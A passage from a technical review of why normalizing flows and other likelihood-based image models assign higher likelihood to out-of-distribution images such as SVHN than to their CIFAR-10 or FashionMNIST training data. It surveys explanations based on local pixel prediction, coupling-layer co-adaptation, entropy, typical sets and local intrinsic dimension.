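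Schirrmeister and colleagues also separated local statistics from subject matter. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. The waves' amplitudes determine how much fine and coarse pattern the image contains, and their phases largely determine where its edges lie, and so what it depicts. The researchers combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. The mixture looked more like the image that supplied the phases, but its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with that of the image that supplied the amplitudes, and below 0.05 with that of the other.

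If high likelihood depends on predictable neighbouring pixels, adding noise should lower it. Kim and Yoon added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to SVHN images and scored them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The AUROC rose steadily and came close to 1 once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01. They attribute this to the higher entropy of the noisy images, a broader explanation that doesn't depend on coupling layers, but the result also fits the explanation based on predictable neighbours.

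### Passing information between layers

Neighbouring pixels can't help a layer that has to predict one half of the image from the other. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore built a three-layer Real NVP with horizontal masks and trained it on FashionMNIST. The first layer changes the bottom half based on the top half, the second changes the top half based on the bottom, and the third changes the bottom half again.

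The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly and seemed to leave the image almost unchanged. The second layer then predicted the top half almost perfectly, even for MNIST digits. A network trained only on clothing can't predict the top of a digit from its bottom half alone, so the first layer must have encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, where the second layer could use it. The third layer recovered the bottom half in the same way. Kirichenko and colleagues call this coupling-layer co-adaptation.

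A made-up example with two pixels shows how a barely visible change can carry the information. The top pixel is 0.7. The bottom pixel is 0.001 and belongs to a dark background, so it is typically within about 0.001 of zero.

1. The first layer adds 0.02 times the top pixel to the bottom pixel, which becomes 0.015.
2. The second layer multiplies the bottom pixel by 50 to predict the top one. The prediction is 0.75, an error of −0.05, and the layer scales this error by 20 to give −1.
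3. The third layer adds 0.001 times the new top value to the bottom pixel, which gives 0.014, and scales the result by 50 to give 0.7.

The second layer would predict any other top pixel equally well, including values that never occur in training. But the scheme gains no likelihood over a single layer that multiplies the bottom pixel by 1,000 and leaves the top pixel alone. The scheme's volume term is log 20 + log 50 = log 1,000, and its outputs are −1 and 0.7. The single layer would have the same volume term and outputs of 1 and 0.7, which give the same likelihood.

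An accurate prediction in one layer is therefore weak evidence that the whole flow gives the image a high likelihood. Only experiments that suppress co-adaptation can show whether it contributes to the wrong rankings. Kirichenko and colleagues demonstrated co-adaptation only with horizontal masks, which make it easy to see, and they present its role under ordinary masks as a hypothesis.

### Edges in the latent vector

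The latent vector has as many values as the image, so one can display it as an image by reversing the squeeze operations. For a Real NVP trained on FashionMNIST, the latent images of both clothing and digits looked like noise, but the edges of the digits showed through. Averaging the latent vector over 40 draws of dequantization noise made these edges clear. For a flow trained on CelebA, the outlines of house numbers and some edges of faces were recognizable.

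We would expect this from layers that predict pixels from their neighbours, since such predictions are worst at edges. A conference reviewer of the paper by Kirichenko and colleagues compared these layers to the PNG image format, which predicts each pixel from those above and to the left and stores the difference.

The paper concludes that flows encode an image's appearance instead of its meaning. The same reviewer objected that matching positions don't establish this, because information about the subject could be spread thinly across the whole vector. Another experiment in the paper supports the objection. Kirichenko and colleagues took a flow trained on CelebA and replaced the latent values for a 10×10 square in the middle of an image with random ones. When they mapped the vector back to an image, the surroundings were almost unchanged but a face appeared in the middle, even in house numbers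 and CIFAR-10 photographs, so the flow had clearly learned something about faces.

### Changing the masks and the networks

If these shortcuts cause the wrong rankings, blocking them should help. Kirichenko and colleagues first compared three masks in Real NVP models with eight coupling layers and no squeeze operation. The horizontal mask mostly prevents a layer from using neighbouring pixels but allows co-adaptation. They introduced a cycle mask to hinder both. It divides the image into quadrants, and each layer changes one quadrant based on the previous quadrant. Information about a quadrant therefore has to pass through the other three before a layer can use it to change that quadrant.

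They then returned to the usual masks and put a bottleneck in the middle of the scale and translation networks. One fully connected layer compresses the signal to a few numbers, and another expands it. A network with a narrow bottleneck can't reproduce its input in detail, which should hinder both shortcuts. They tried widths of 10, 50 and 100 on FashionMNIST, and 30, 80 and 150 on CelebA.

| Change | Trained on FashionMNIST, compared with MNIST | Trained on CelebA, compared with SVHN |
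|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard mask | MNIST higher | SVHN higher |
| Horizontal mask | MNIST higher on average, but less so | SVHN higher on average, but less so |
| Cycle mask | FashionMNIST higher on average | SVHN slightly higher |
| Bottleneck | FashionMNIST higher, with less overlap at 10 and 50 than at 100 | SVHN slightly higher, though narrower bottlenecks helped |

The interventions corrected the ranking of the greyscale images but only narrowed the gap for the colour images. As expected, with a bottleneck of width 10, the middle layers could no longer predict the pixels of a digit accurately, and their outputs for digits looked like pieces of clothing.

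These experiments are the best causal evidence in the paper because they change the architecture and keep the data fixed, but each intervention changes more than one thing. With eight layers, the cycle mask changes each pixel only twice, while the other masks change it four times, so the flow with the cycle mask is probably weaker overall. The bottleneck restricts the networks' capacity, but it also adds fully connected layers to networks that are otherwise convolutional, which may help by themselves.

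Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced the convolutional networks in Glow with fully connected ones and trained the model on FashionMNIST. The AUROC against MNIST rose from 0.15 to 0.81, which suggests that the type of layer affects the ranking. Narrowing the bottleneck from 100 to 50 keeps the same kinds of layer, so the resulting improvement must come from reduced capacity.

The fully connected Glow detected anomalies better than the convolutional version but modelled FashionMNIST less well. It scored 4.8 bits per dimension, compared with 2.9 for the convolutional version, a loss of more than 1,000 nats per image. Convolutions exploit local regularities, which greatly improves the likelihood of clothing but seems to improve that of digits even more. Choosing between the two flows by held-out likelihood would therefore favour the much worse detector.

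### Training a flow to reject one dataset

Changing the training objective works too, but only against anomalies known in advance. In the experiment that pushed the likelihood of one unfamiliar dataset down, Kirichenko and colleagues maximized

average of log p(x) over the training set − average of log p(x) over the unfamiliar images with log p(x) > c

The cutoff c, which was −30,000 nats for greyscale images, stops the flow from lowering the second likelihood forever.

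Each flow learned to reject the chosen dataset but not others, presumably because it could do so using any feature that distinguishes the two training sets. Training against a broader set of images may help. Kirichenko and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues trained PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of Tiny Images, a huge and varied collection. The trained model gave CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood than every other benchmark dataset they tried.

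### Batch normalization in training mode

The high likelihood of unfamiliar images can depend on which statistics batch normalization uses. During training, it takes its means and variances from the current batch, and in normal use from the whole training set. In *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, Song, Song and Ermon (2019) scored images in both modes, using a Real NVP with batch normalization inside its scale and translation networks. The table gives the scores in bits per dimension.

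| Trained on | Scored images | Training-set statistics | Batch statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.92 | 2.94 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.74 | 9.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.48 | 3.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.44 | 11.10 |

When the networks normalize each batch by its own mean and variance, the log-likelihood of a typical SVHN image drops by about 18,400 nats, while that of a CIFAR-10 image barely changes. These statistics differ between a batch of house numbers and the training data, so using them changes the signals inside the networks. Song and colleagues illustrate this with a variable distributed uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, where the training data had a variance of 1. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation stretches the variable by a factor of √12 (about 3.5), which lowers the likelihood.

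The drop is consistent with Kirichenko and colleagues' explanation that house numbers score highly only as long as the networks predict their pixels accurately, and that a large scale output turns even a small error into a large penalty. The latent vectors also support this explanation. With batch statistics, the shape of a handwritten 7 was clearly visible in the latent vector of a flow trained on FashionMNIST, while clothing left no visible structure.

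Song and colleagues turned the effect into a test. They score each image twice, in a batch with 10% test images and in one with 90%, with training images making up the rest, and flag the image if its likelihood changes a lot. With Real NVP, this gave an AUROC of 1.00 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.98 for CIFAR-10 against ImageNet. But the test needs many images from the same unfamiliar source at once, which Kirichenko and colleagues consider unrealistic in most applications. A detector that inspects parts one at a time would have no such batch. The test also doesn't apply to Glow as published, because Glow's actnorm layers don't use batch statistics after initialization.

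The effect also occurs in models without coupling layers. The test gave an AUROC of 0.99 with PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and 1.00 with a variational autoencoder on FashionMNIST against MNIST.

### Failures without scale networks or coupling layers

The scale network isn't necessary for a wrong ranking, because the constant-volume Glow of Nalisnick and colleagues also ranked SVHN above CIFAR-10. Such a flow can still predict pixels from their neighbors. With s = 0, a coupling layer outputs the prediction error, and the Gaussian term of the log-likelihood falls by half the square of that error. An image with predictable pixels therefore gets a shorter latent vector and a higher likelihood, even though the volume term is the same for every image.

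PixelCNN fails on the same image pairs but has no coupling layers, so coupling-layer co-adaptation can't explain its failure. In *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021) tested how far local prediction alone accounts for this failure. They trained an ordinary PixelCNN and a local version that predicts each pixel only from earlier pixels at most three rows or columns away. The table again gives bits per dimension.

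| Trained on | Scored images | Full PixelCNN | Local version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA, shrunk to 32×32 | 3.33 | 3.35 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 |

The local version reproduces the wrong ranking in full, even though it has no access to the overall shape of an object and its samples have no recognizable subject. Access to more distant pixels improved the CIFAR-10 score by 0.13 bits per dimension and left the SVHN score unchanged. A detector needs this kind of dataset-specific knowledge, but the gain is only about an eighth of the 0.99-bit gap between the two datasets.

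These numbers also help address an objection to the argument about flows. The reviewer who questioned the latent displays pointed out that flows generate recognizable faces, digits and clothes, which they could hardly do if they had learned only local texture. On this view, the flow learns the subject of an image, but the subject contributes little to the likelihood. The reviewer roughly illustrated this with an image whose meaning takes perhaps 20 bits and whose pixel values take 20,000, so that a 0.1% variation in the local statistics would obscure the meaning. In their published version, Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge that flows often generate images similar in meaning to the training data, and leave open how they do it.

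Schirrmeister and colleagues found direct support for this view. In a Glow with three scales, they combined the last scale's latent variables from one image with the other scales' latent variables from another. The last scale alone determined what kind of object the resulting image showed, but the likelihood contributions of the first two scales varied far more between images, so they dominated the total.

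That also answers part of another criticism, that the paper's main displays cover only the first two or three layers. Early layers of image classifiers also respond mostly to edges, yet the classifiers recognize objects. Detection depends on how much each layer contributes to the score, which Kirichenko and colleagues did not measure. The meta-reviewer, who summed up the reviews, found the experiments well thought out but wanted the paper to make clear from the start that it concerned one type of flow. The published paper offers the extension to other flows only as a hypothesis.

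Variational autoencoders are harder to explain this way. They usually compress the whole image into a narrow latent vector, but they also rank SVHN above CIFAR-10, so a bottleneck is not enough to correct the ranking in every kind of model. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reviews work on several model families, including autoencoders, and identifies the influence of low-level features that carry over between datasets as a common factor.

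The number of dimensions may also matter. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) reports a synthetic experiment in which the likelihood became a worse detector as dimensions were added, regardless of the volume term. High dimension can't be the full explanation for images, though, because Real NVP ranked the same datasets correctly when Kirichenko and colleagues trained it on 1,792 features from an image classifier instead of 3,072 pixel values.

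## Why simpler data can receive higher likelihood

Flows, variational autoencoders and PixelCNN all assign higher likelihood to simpler images than to the kind they were trained on. This happens with house numbers when the training images are photographs, and with digits when they are clothing. Because such different models make the same errors, several explanations start from the data instead of the network. Some of them apply even to a model that has learned the normal data perfectly.

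### A Gaussian example

Suppose normal inputs follow a standard Gaussian in D dimensions, N(0, I), and the model has learned this density exactly. The matching flow is the identity map, with s = 0 and t = 0. The anomalies follow N(0, 0.81·I), so they have the same centre, but each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.9 instead of 1.

The model's log-density is −½‖x‖² plus a constant. The average of ‖x‖² is D for normal inputs and 0.81·D for anomalies, so the anomalies have the higher average log-likelihood, by

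½·(D − 0.81·D) = 0.095·D nats

| Dimensions | Anomalies' advantage (nats) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 9.5 | 0.15 |
| 3,072 | 292 | practically 0 |

The simpler data's average log-likelihood advantage grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, D, but the spread of the scores grows only with √D. In 3,072 dimensions, the difference in log-likelihood between a random anomaly and a random normal input has a standard deviation of about 50 nats. The average difference of 292 nats is almost six times that, so the anomaly receives the higher likelihood in nearly every pair.

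The failure occurs in one direction only. If the model instead learns N(0, 0.81·I) as the distribution of normal inputs, those inputs receive a log-likelihood about 360 nats higher than the anomalies, and the AUROC is practically 1. CIFAR-10 and SVHN show the same asymmetry.

A difference in means works against the inversion, but it has to be fairly large. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon show that for Gaussians like these, the anomalies have the higher average likelihood as long as

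‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² < D·(σ_P² − σ_Q²)

where P is the distribution of normal inputs and Q that of anomalies. In the example, one could shift every coordinate of the anomalies by up to 0.43 standard deviations and they would still win.

### Same mean, smaller variance

Nalisnick and colleagues applied similar reasoning to trained flows in their 2018 paper. They approximated log p by a quadratic function around a point x0, which gives

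E_Q[log p] − E_P[log p] ≈ gᵀ(μ_Q − μ_P) + ½·Tr[A·(Σ_Q − Σ_P)]

Here g and A are the gradient and the matrix of second derivatives of log p at x0, μ and Σ are the means and covariance matrices of the two datasets, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If both datasets have mean x0, the first term is zero. In the Gaussian example, A is −I, and the second term gives exactly 0.095·D because the log-density is quadratic.

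For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, equal means are a tolerable approximation. The average value of each SVHN pixel lies within the range of CIFAR-10's averages, and no pixel's average differs by more than 38 grey levels. With a constant-volume Glow the volume term has no derivatives, and the formula reduces to

E_SVHN[log p] − E_CIFAR-10[log p] ≈ ½·(12.3·α₁² + 6.5·α₂² + 14.5·α₃²)

The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in each colour channel, summed over the 1,024 pixel positions. The α values depend on the weights of the 1×1 convolutions, but they are squared, so the result can't be negative whatever the weights are. Over all three channels, SVHN has about 82% of CIFAR-10's variance, close to the 81% in the Gaussian example.

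Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. A result that doesn't depend on the weights would explain why averaging five models or stopping training earlier made so little difference. Changing the latent distribution to, say, a Laplace or logistic wouldn't help either, because the sign is the same for every log-concave density (one whose logarithm curves downwards everywhere). The argument also predicts the results for the flow trained on ImageNet. Of the colour datasets they compared, ImageNet has the largest variance and SVHN the smallest, and the likelihoods are in the reverse order.

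They also tested the idea by moving all pixel values towards mid-grey (128), which shrinks the variance but leaves the subject recognizable. This greying raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. That is good evidence that low contrast raises the likelihood, and it agrees with Bomatter and colleagues' later results for photographs with reduced contrast. But greying also shrinks the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the result fits Kirichenko and colleagues' explanation, based on predictable neighbours, just as well.

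The formula has several limits:

- The quadratic approximation is accurate only near x0, and Nalisnick and colleagues themselves call it crude. Most images lie far from the average image.
- The derivation treats the covariance matrices as diagonal, which would mean that pixels are uncorrelated.
- It also takes the derivatives of an additive coupling layer to be those of a constant shift, although the shift t(x1) changes with x1. The claim that the sign holds for any weights depends on this simplification.
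- It doesn't cover Real NVP or the usual Glow. Their scale networks make the volume term vary with the input, which adds second derivatives of unknown sign.

Kim and Yoon's noise experiment also shows that variance can't be the whole explanation. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 increases SVHN's variance by only about 0.2%. Yet noise only slightly stronger than this brought the AUROC close to 1.

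### The entropy identity

Such noise hardly changes how widely the pixel values spread, but it makes neighbouring pixels much worse at predicting each other. Entropy captures this difference. The entropy of a distribution Q with density q is

H(Q) = −E_Q[log q]

and it is low when the data occupy a small volume, either because each value varies little or because the values determine one another. Take two Gaussian pixels with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99. Adding independent noise with variance 0.01 to each raises their variance by 1% and their entropy by 0.35 nats. Raising both variances by 1% without changing the correlation would add only 0.01 nats.

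Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, relate entropy to the likelihood gap through an exact identity. For the anomalies' distribution Q and the model p, the KL divergence is

KL(Q‖p) = E_Q[log q − log p] = −H(Q) − E_Q[log p]

Rearranging gives the average log-likelihood of the anomalies:

E_Q[log p] = −KL(Q‖p) − H(Q)

The same holds for the normal data P, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

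E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

A detector needs the left side to be positive. The first term on the right helps, because it is large when the anomalies differ from what the model has learned. The second term is the model's error on normal data, which training reduces. The entropies don't depend on the model, so training can't change their contribution.

For the Gaussian example in 3,072 dimensions, the terms are:

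| Term | Nats |
|---|---|
| KL(Q‖p) | 31.83 |
| −KL(P‖p) | 0 |
| H(Q) − H(P) | −323.67 |
| Total | −291.84 |

The total matches the direct calculation. The anomalies differ from the normal data by 31.83 nats, but the entropy difference is ten times larger and has the opposite sign. In general, a perfect model assigns the anomalies a higher average log-likelihood whenever H(P) − H(Q) exceeds KL(Q‖P).

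Anomalies could score higher on average even if many pairs were ranked correctly, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also bound the probability that an individual pair is misranked. If m is the anomalies' average advantage in log-likelihood and v is the variance of the difference between the two log-likelihoods, then by Chebyshev's inequality an anomaly outscores a normal input with probability at least 1 − v/m². In the example, v is about 2,544 and m is 291.84, so at least 97% of pairs are in the wrong order. The true figure is much closer to 100%, but the bound holds whatever the shape of the distributions.

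Nobody knows the entropies of these image datasets. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem didn't measure them, because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions. They argue from how the images look that CIFAR-10 is far more complex than SVHN, and FashionMNIST than MNIST.

Nalisnick and colleagues reported that a Glow trained on SVHN scored about 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN. No model's average score on a dataset can be below the dataset's entropy, so SVHN's entropy is at most about 2.057. The flow trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.332 higher on SVHN. That score is the sum of SVHN's entropy and its divergence from the CIFAR-10 flow, so the divergence is at least 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 707 nats per image. By this measure, SVHN does differ substantially from the distribution the CIFAR-10 flow learned.

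CIFAR-10's own score of 3.464 is higher still, but it is also exactly the sum of CIFAR-10's entropy and the model's error. Jet later reached 3.02, so at least 0.44 bits of the 3.464 is error. We don't know how much of the rest is entropy, so the claim that entropy accounts for most of the gap is plausible but unproven.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem themselves raise another objection, which is that the identity assumes both kinds of data can occur in the same regions of the input space. If CIFAR-10's true distribution gives house numbers a density of zero, KL(Q‖P) is infinite, and a perfect model would reject every one of them. Real flows don't, which Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem take as a sign that poor fit may be part of the cause.

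### How the gap grows with dimension

In the Gaussian example, each added dimension gives the anomalies another 0.095 nats. Kim, Phee and Yoon ask how far this holds in general, using the entropy identity for a model that has converged to P. If the coordinates of the normal data are independent and all have the same distribution, and the anomalies' coordinates also share one distribution, the gap is

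D·(KL(q₁‖p₁) + H(q₁) − H(p₁))

where p₁ and q₁ are the distributions of a single coordinate. Any inversion then grows in exact proportion to D, and so does any gap in the right direction. High dimension magnifies the difference but doesn't determine its sign.

Their main theorem lets the coordinates have different distributions and gives a weaker result. When the ranking is inverted, it shows only that

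E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] ≥ D·δ

where δ is the most negative value of H(q_i) − H(p_i) for any coordinate i. This bounds the gap from below, so it limits how bad the inversion can be and doesn't show that it gets worse. Suppose that only one of the 3,072 coordinates has variance 0.81 and that the others are the same in both distributions. The gap is −0.095 nats however many coordinates there are, while the bound falls to −323.7.

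To show that the gap itself must fall, Kim, Phee and Yoon make the stronger assumption that the entropy difference exceeds the divergence in each coordinate. If this excess also doesn't shrink as dimensions are added, and the variance of the log-likelihood difference grows no faster than D, the AUROC is at most a constant divided by D. This bound is about 92/D for the Gaussian example. A further theorem allows dependence within blocks of coordinates, but it requires the blocks of normal data to be independent of each other and again gives only a lower bound. Neighbouring pixels don't divide into independent blocks, so the theorems apply to images only by analogy.

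Experiments on images partly fill this gap. Kim, Phee and Yoon reduced each image to between 30 and 1,024 components using independent component analysis, a linear transformation that makes the components as independent as possible. They then trained a Real NVP with fully connected networks on these components. The table gives the model's AUROC.

| Trained on, compared with | 1,024 components | 512 | 256 | 30 |
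|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.231 | 0.292 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.084 | 0.116 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
| CelebA, SVHN | 0.121 | 0.178 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-100 | 0.993 | 0.954 | 0.914 | 0.862 |

With fewer components, the inverted rankings become less extreme and the correct ranking becomes less reliable, as expected if higher dimension magnifies a gap in either direction. But none of the inverted pairs reaches 0.5, even with 30 components. Discarding components also discards image detail, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of fewer dimensions from the effect of lost information.

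Other versions of the experiment gave less regular results. With principal components, which are uncorrelated but not independent, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN fell at first, from 0.126 with 1,024 components to 0.095 with 512. Shrinking whole images from 32×32 to 16×16 pixels raised a convolutional Glow's AUROC for the same pair from 0.072 to 0.359, and at 8×8 pixels the ranking of CelebA against SVHN was no longer inverted. But shrinking also improved the AUROC with SVHN as the normal data and CelebA as the anomalies, from an already good 0.985 to 0.998, which the theorems don't predict. Kim, Phee and Yoon suggest that resizing lowers the entropy of images with complex textures.

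Higher dimension can also hurt detection for reasons unrelated to entropy. In the same paper's synthetic experiment, the normal and anomalous data came from Gaussians with the same entropy but different means. A perfect model would give the normal data the higher average likelihood, yet the AUROC of NICE and Real NVP fell towards 0.5 as the number of dimensions rose into the thousands, so the trained flows must have been imperfect. The effect disappeared when the networks used hyperbolic tangent activations, and Kim, Phee and Yoon don't attribute it to dimension alone.

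### The typical set

A flow trained on CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers, even though it assigns them such high density. The Gaussian example shows how this can happen, since a distribution's samples can fall almost entirely outside its densest region.

The density of a standard Gaussian is highest at the origin. In 3,072 dimensions, the log-density there is 1,536 nats above the average for samples. The log-density of samples has a standard deviation of 39 nats, so the value at the origin is 39 standard deviations above the average. Almost all samples are between 53 and 58 units from the origin, because there is far more volume at that distance than near the centre. As one moves outwards, the volume at first grows faster than the density falls.

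The typical set is the region where the samples do fall. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, use the definition from information theory. An input is typical if its negative log-likelihood is close to the model's entropy:

|−log p(x) − H(p)| ≤ ε

For the standard Gaussian this becomes ½·|‖x‖² − D| ≤ ε, which is a thin shell of radius √D, or about 55.4 here. The anomalies from N(0, 0.81·I) lie in a shell of radius 49.9. They have higher density than normal inputs, but the chance that the model generates a sample so close to the origin is less than one in 100 trillion.

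In their 2019 paper, Nalisnick and colleagues illustrate this with a Gaussian centred on a uniform grey image. That image has the highest density, but samples from the Gaussian never look like it. Similarly, a flow trained on FashionMNIST gave an all-black image the highest likelihood of any input they tried, but they never saw it generate one. They conjecture that images of house numbers likewise lie in a region of high density outside the typical set of a CIFAR-10 flow. Choi, Jang and Alemi had earlier considered the same explanation and judged that it wasn't a crucial factor.

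This account gives a reason to treat unusually high likelihoods as suspicious, as typicality tests do. But an input with a typical likelihood can still be anomalous, because typicality is defined only by log p(x), and very different inputs can have the same value. For a Glow trained on CelebA, the log-likelihoods of faces, CIFAR-10 images and CIFAR-100 images all peaked at nearly the same value. The average for the CIFAR images was even closer to the training average than the average for held-out faces was. A PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST gave a similar overlap with the letters in NotMNIST.

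### High density with little probability

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, also start from the fact that flows don't generate the inputs they score so highly. They assume that familiar and unfamiliar images don't overlap, and object that explanations based on entropy and typicality tacitly depend on them overlapping. Their explanation is that a model can put a very high density on a region so thin that it holds almost no probability.

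They illustrate it with a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. One is a flat disc with standard deviation σ in two directions and a tiny ε in the third. It stands for the normal data and holds nearly all the probability. The other is a needle far away, with standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in the other two. It holds only a small share δ of the probability. The density at the needle's centre is higher than at the disc's by a factor of about

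δ·σ / ε

With σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁹, the needle is 1,000 times as dense as the disc, but only one sample in a million comes from it. Training barely penalizes the needle, because assigning it a millionth of the probability lowers the average log-likelihood of the normal data by only a millionth of a nat.

The two shapes differ in their local intrinsic dimension (LID), the number of directions in which one can move from a point and stay within the structure that the data form. It is 2 on the disc and 1 on the needle. For a point on a circle drawn in a plane it is 1, although the plane has two dimensions. Kamkari and colleagues define the volume around a point informally as the ratio of probability to density, and in the example this is proportional to

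ε³·(σ/ε)^LID

Each dimension that a structure lacks reduces its volume by a factor of σ/ε, which is a billion here. Data of low intrinsic dimension can therefore have high density but negligible probability.

This also explains the direction of the failure. If a flow trained on SVHN gave high density to the more varied CIFAR-10 photographs, the region of high density would cover a much larger volume and hold a lot of probability, so the flow would generate such photographs. Consistent with this explanation, CIFAR-10 has a higher estimated intrinsic dimension than SVHN. Kim, Phee and Yoon cite earlier estimates of 26 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and 19 for SVHN by one method, and 11 and 7 by another.

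The geometry shows that such a narrow density peak is possible, but not why a flow would put one where images of house numbers lie. To explain this, Kamkari and colleagues rely on work by Kirichenko and colleagues and by Schirrmeister and colleagues on local regularities that most images share.

### Testing likelihood and intrinsic dimension together

If this account is right, combining likelihood with local intrinsic dimension (LID) should catch anomalies that either measure would miss alone. Kamkari and colleagues accept an input only if both its log-likelihood and its estimated LID are above a cutoff. They therefore flag inputs with low likelihood, as usual, and also those with high likelihood but low LID.

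The estimate of local intrinsic dimension (LID) uses the Jacobian of the map from the latent vector back to the image. Its singular values measure how much the map stretches a small step in each of D perpendicular directions. Because a flow is invertible, all of them are above zero, so the LID is formally always D. In practice many are tiny, so the estimate counts only those above a threshold τ.

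No single τ worked well for every dataset, so the method sets τ using only training images. Local principal component analysis gives a separate estimate of their average intrinsic dimension, based on how each image's nearest neighbours are arranged. The method then adjusts τ until the flow's average estimate matches. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, this raised the AUROC from 0.730 with a fixed τ of 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.936. However, computing all the singular values takes on the order of D³ operations per image, which coupling layers otherwise avoid.

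The table gives the AUROC of each score alone and of the combined test.

| Trained on, compared with | Likelihood | LID | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| MNIST, FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.014 | 0.987 |

As the geometric account predicts, local intrinsic dimension (LID) is low for the unfamiliar images whose likelihood is too high. LID alone performs badly when the unfamiliar images are the more complex ones, so the test needs both LID and likelihood. The gains were smaller when the image sets were closer in complexity. The AUROC rose from 0.391 to 0.655 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA, and only from 0.521 to 0.562 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

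The combined figures are somewhat optimistic. Many pairs of cutoffs give the same false-alarm rate, and the calculation uses the pair that catches the most anomalies, which can be found only with labelled anomalies. In all four rows, the combined AUROC equals that of the better single score. A real detector has to fix both cutoffs in advance and divide its false alarms between them. If the LID scores were Gaussian with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.936 would mean catching about 69% of house numbers at a 5% false-alarm rate. Reserving half of those false alarms for the likelihood cutoff would reduce this to about 58%.

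Unlike Real NVP and Glow, the flows in these experiments use coupling layers that transform each value with a spline, a flexible curve made of several pieces. Kamkari and colleagues also trained Glow, but chose splines because Glow's samples had visible artefacts, which they attribute to the numerical properties of affine coupling layers.

For images generated by the flow trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC against MNIST was 0.000 with the likelihood alone and 0.999 with both scores. A mismatch between the model and its training data can't explain this result, because the samples come from the model. The result therefore supports the idea that the digits lie in a region of high density but little probability.

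The flow trained on MNIST almost always gave real digits higher likelihoods than clothing (AUROC 1.000), but it gave its own generated digits lower likelihoods than clothing (AUROC 0.007). Kamkari and colleagues suggest that real images of any kind produce early latent variables very close to zero, while those of generated images have a standard deviation of 1 by construction. A flow that had learned the distribution of digits perfectly would give real and generated digits the same range of likelihoods, so these flows are far from the perfect models that the results on dimension assume.

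## Whether a better density model would solve the problem

If trained flows estimate the density poorly, a better density model might rank house numbers below photographs. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) argues that even the true density would not guarantee this ranking, so the problem is using density to detect anomalies. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) responds that the true density would reject house numbers, and attributes the failure to the trained models.

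### Density depends on the choice of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh propose, by analogy with classification, that with unlimited data and capacity, the result of anomaly detection should not change under any continuous, invertible change of representation. Such a change loses no information, so a classifier with unlimited data and capacity should label a picture of a cat the same way whether the picture is stored as raw pixels or in encrypted form.

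A density threshold doesn't meet this requirement, because a change of representation alters volumes and therefore densities. A linear change, such as standardizing a column, preserves the ranking of densities, but a nonlinear one can change it. Suppose one replaces each value by the fraction of normal values below it. The normal data are then uniform between 0 and 1, and every value has density 1, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can distinguish one value from another. The same method works in D dimensions if one transforms the coordinates in order, conditioning each on the ones before it.

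Le Lan and Dinh's first proposition goes further. Suppose the true density p is positive everywhere on a convex region, and h is any continuous score that stays above some positive number. Then there is a continuous, invertible map f for which the transformed density at f(x) equals h(x) for every x.

The proof stretches a single coordinate. The map keeps the first D − 1 coordinates and replaces the last one by

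f_D(x) = ∫₀^{x_D} p(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) / h(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) dt

The integrand is positive, so f_D rises with x_D and the map is invertible. As in a coupling layer, the Jacobian is triangular. Its diagonal entries are all 1 except the last, which is p(x)/h(x). By the change-of-variables formula, the new density is

p(x) / (p(x)/h(x)) = h(x)

The score h doesn't have to integrate to 1 over the original space, because the map changes the volume to compensate.

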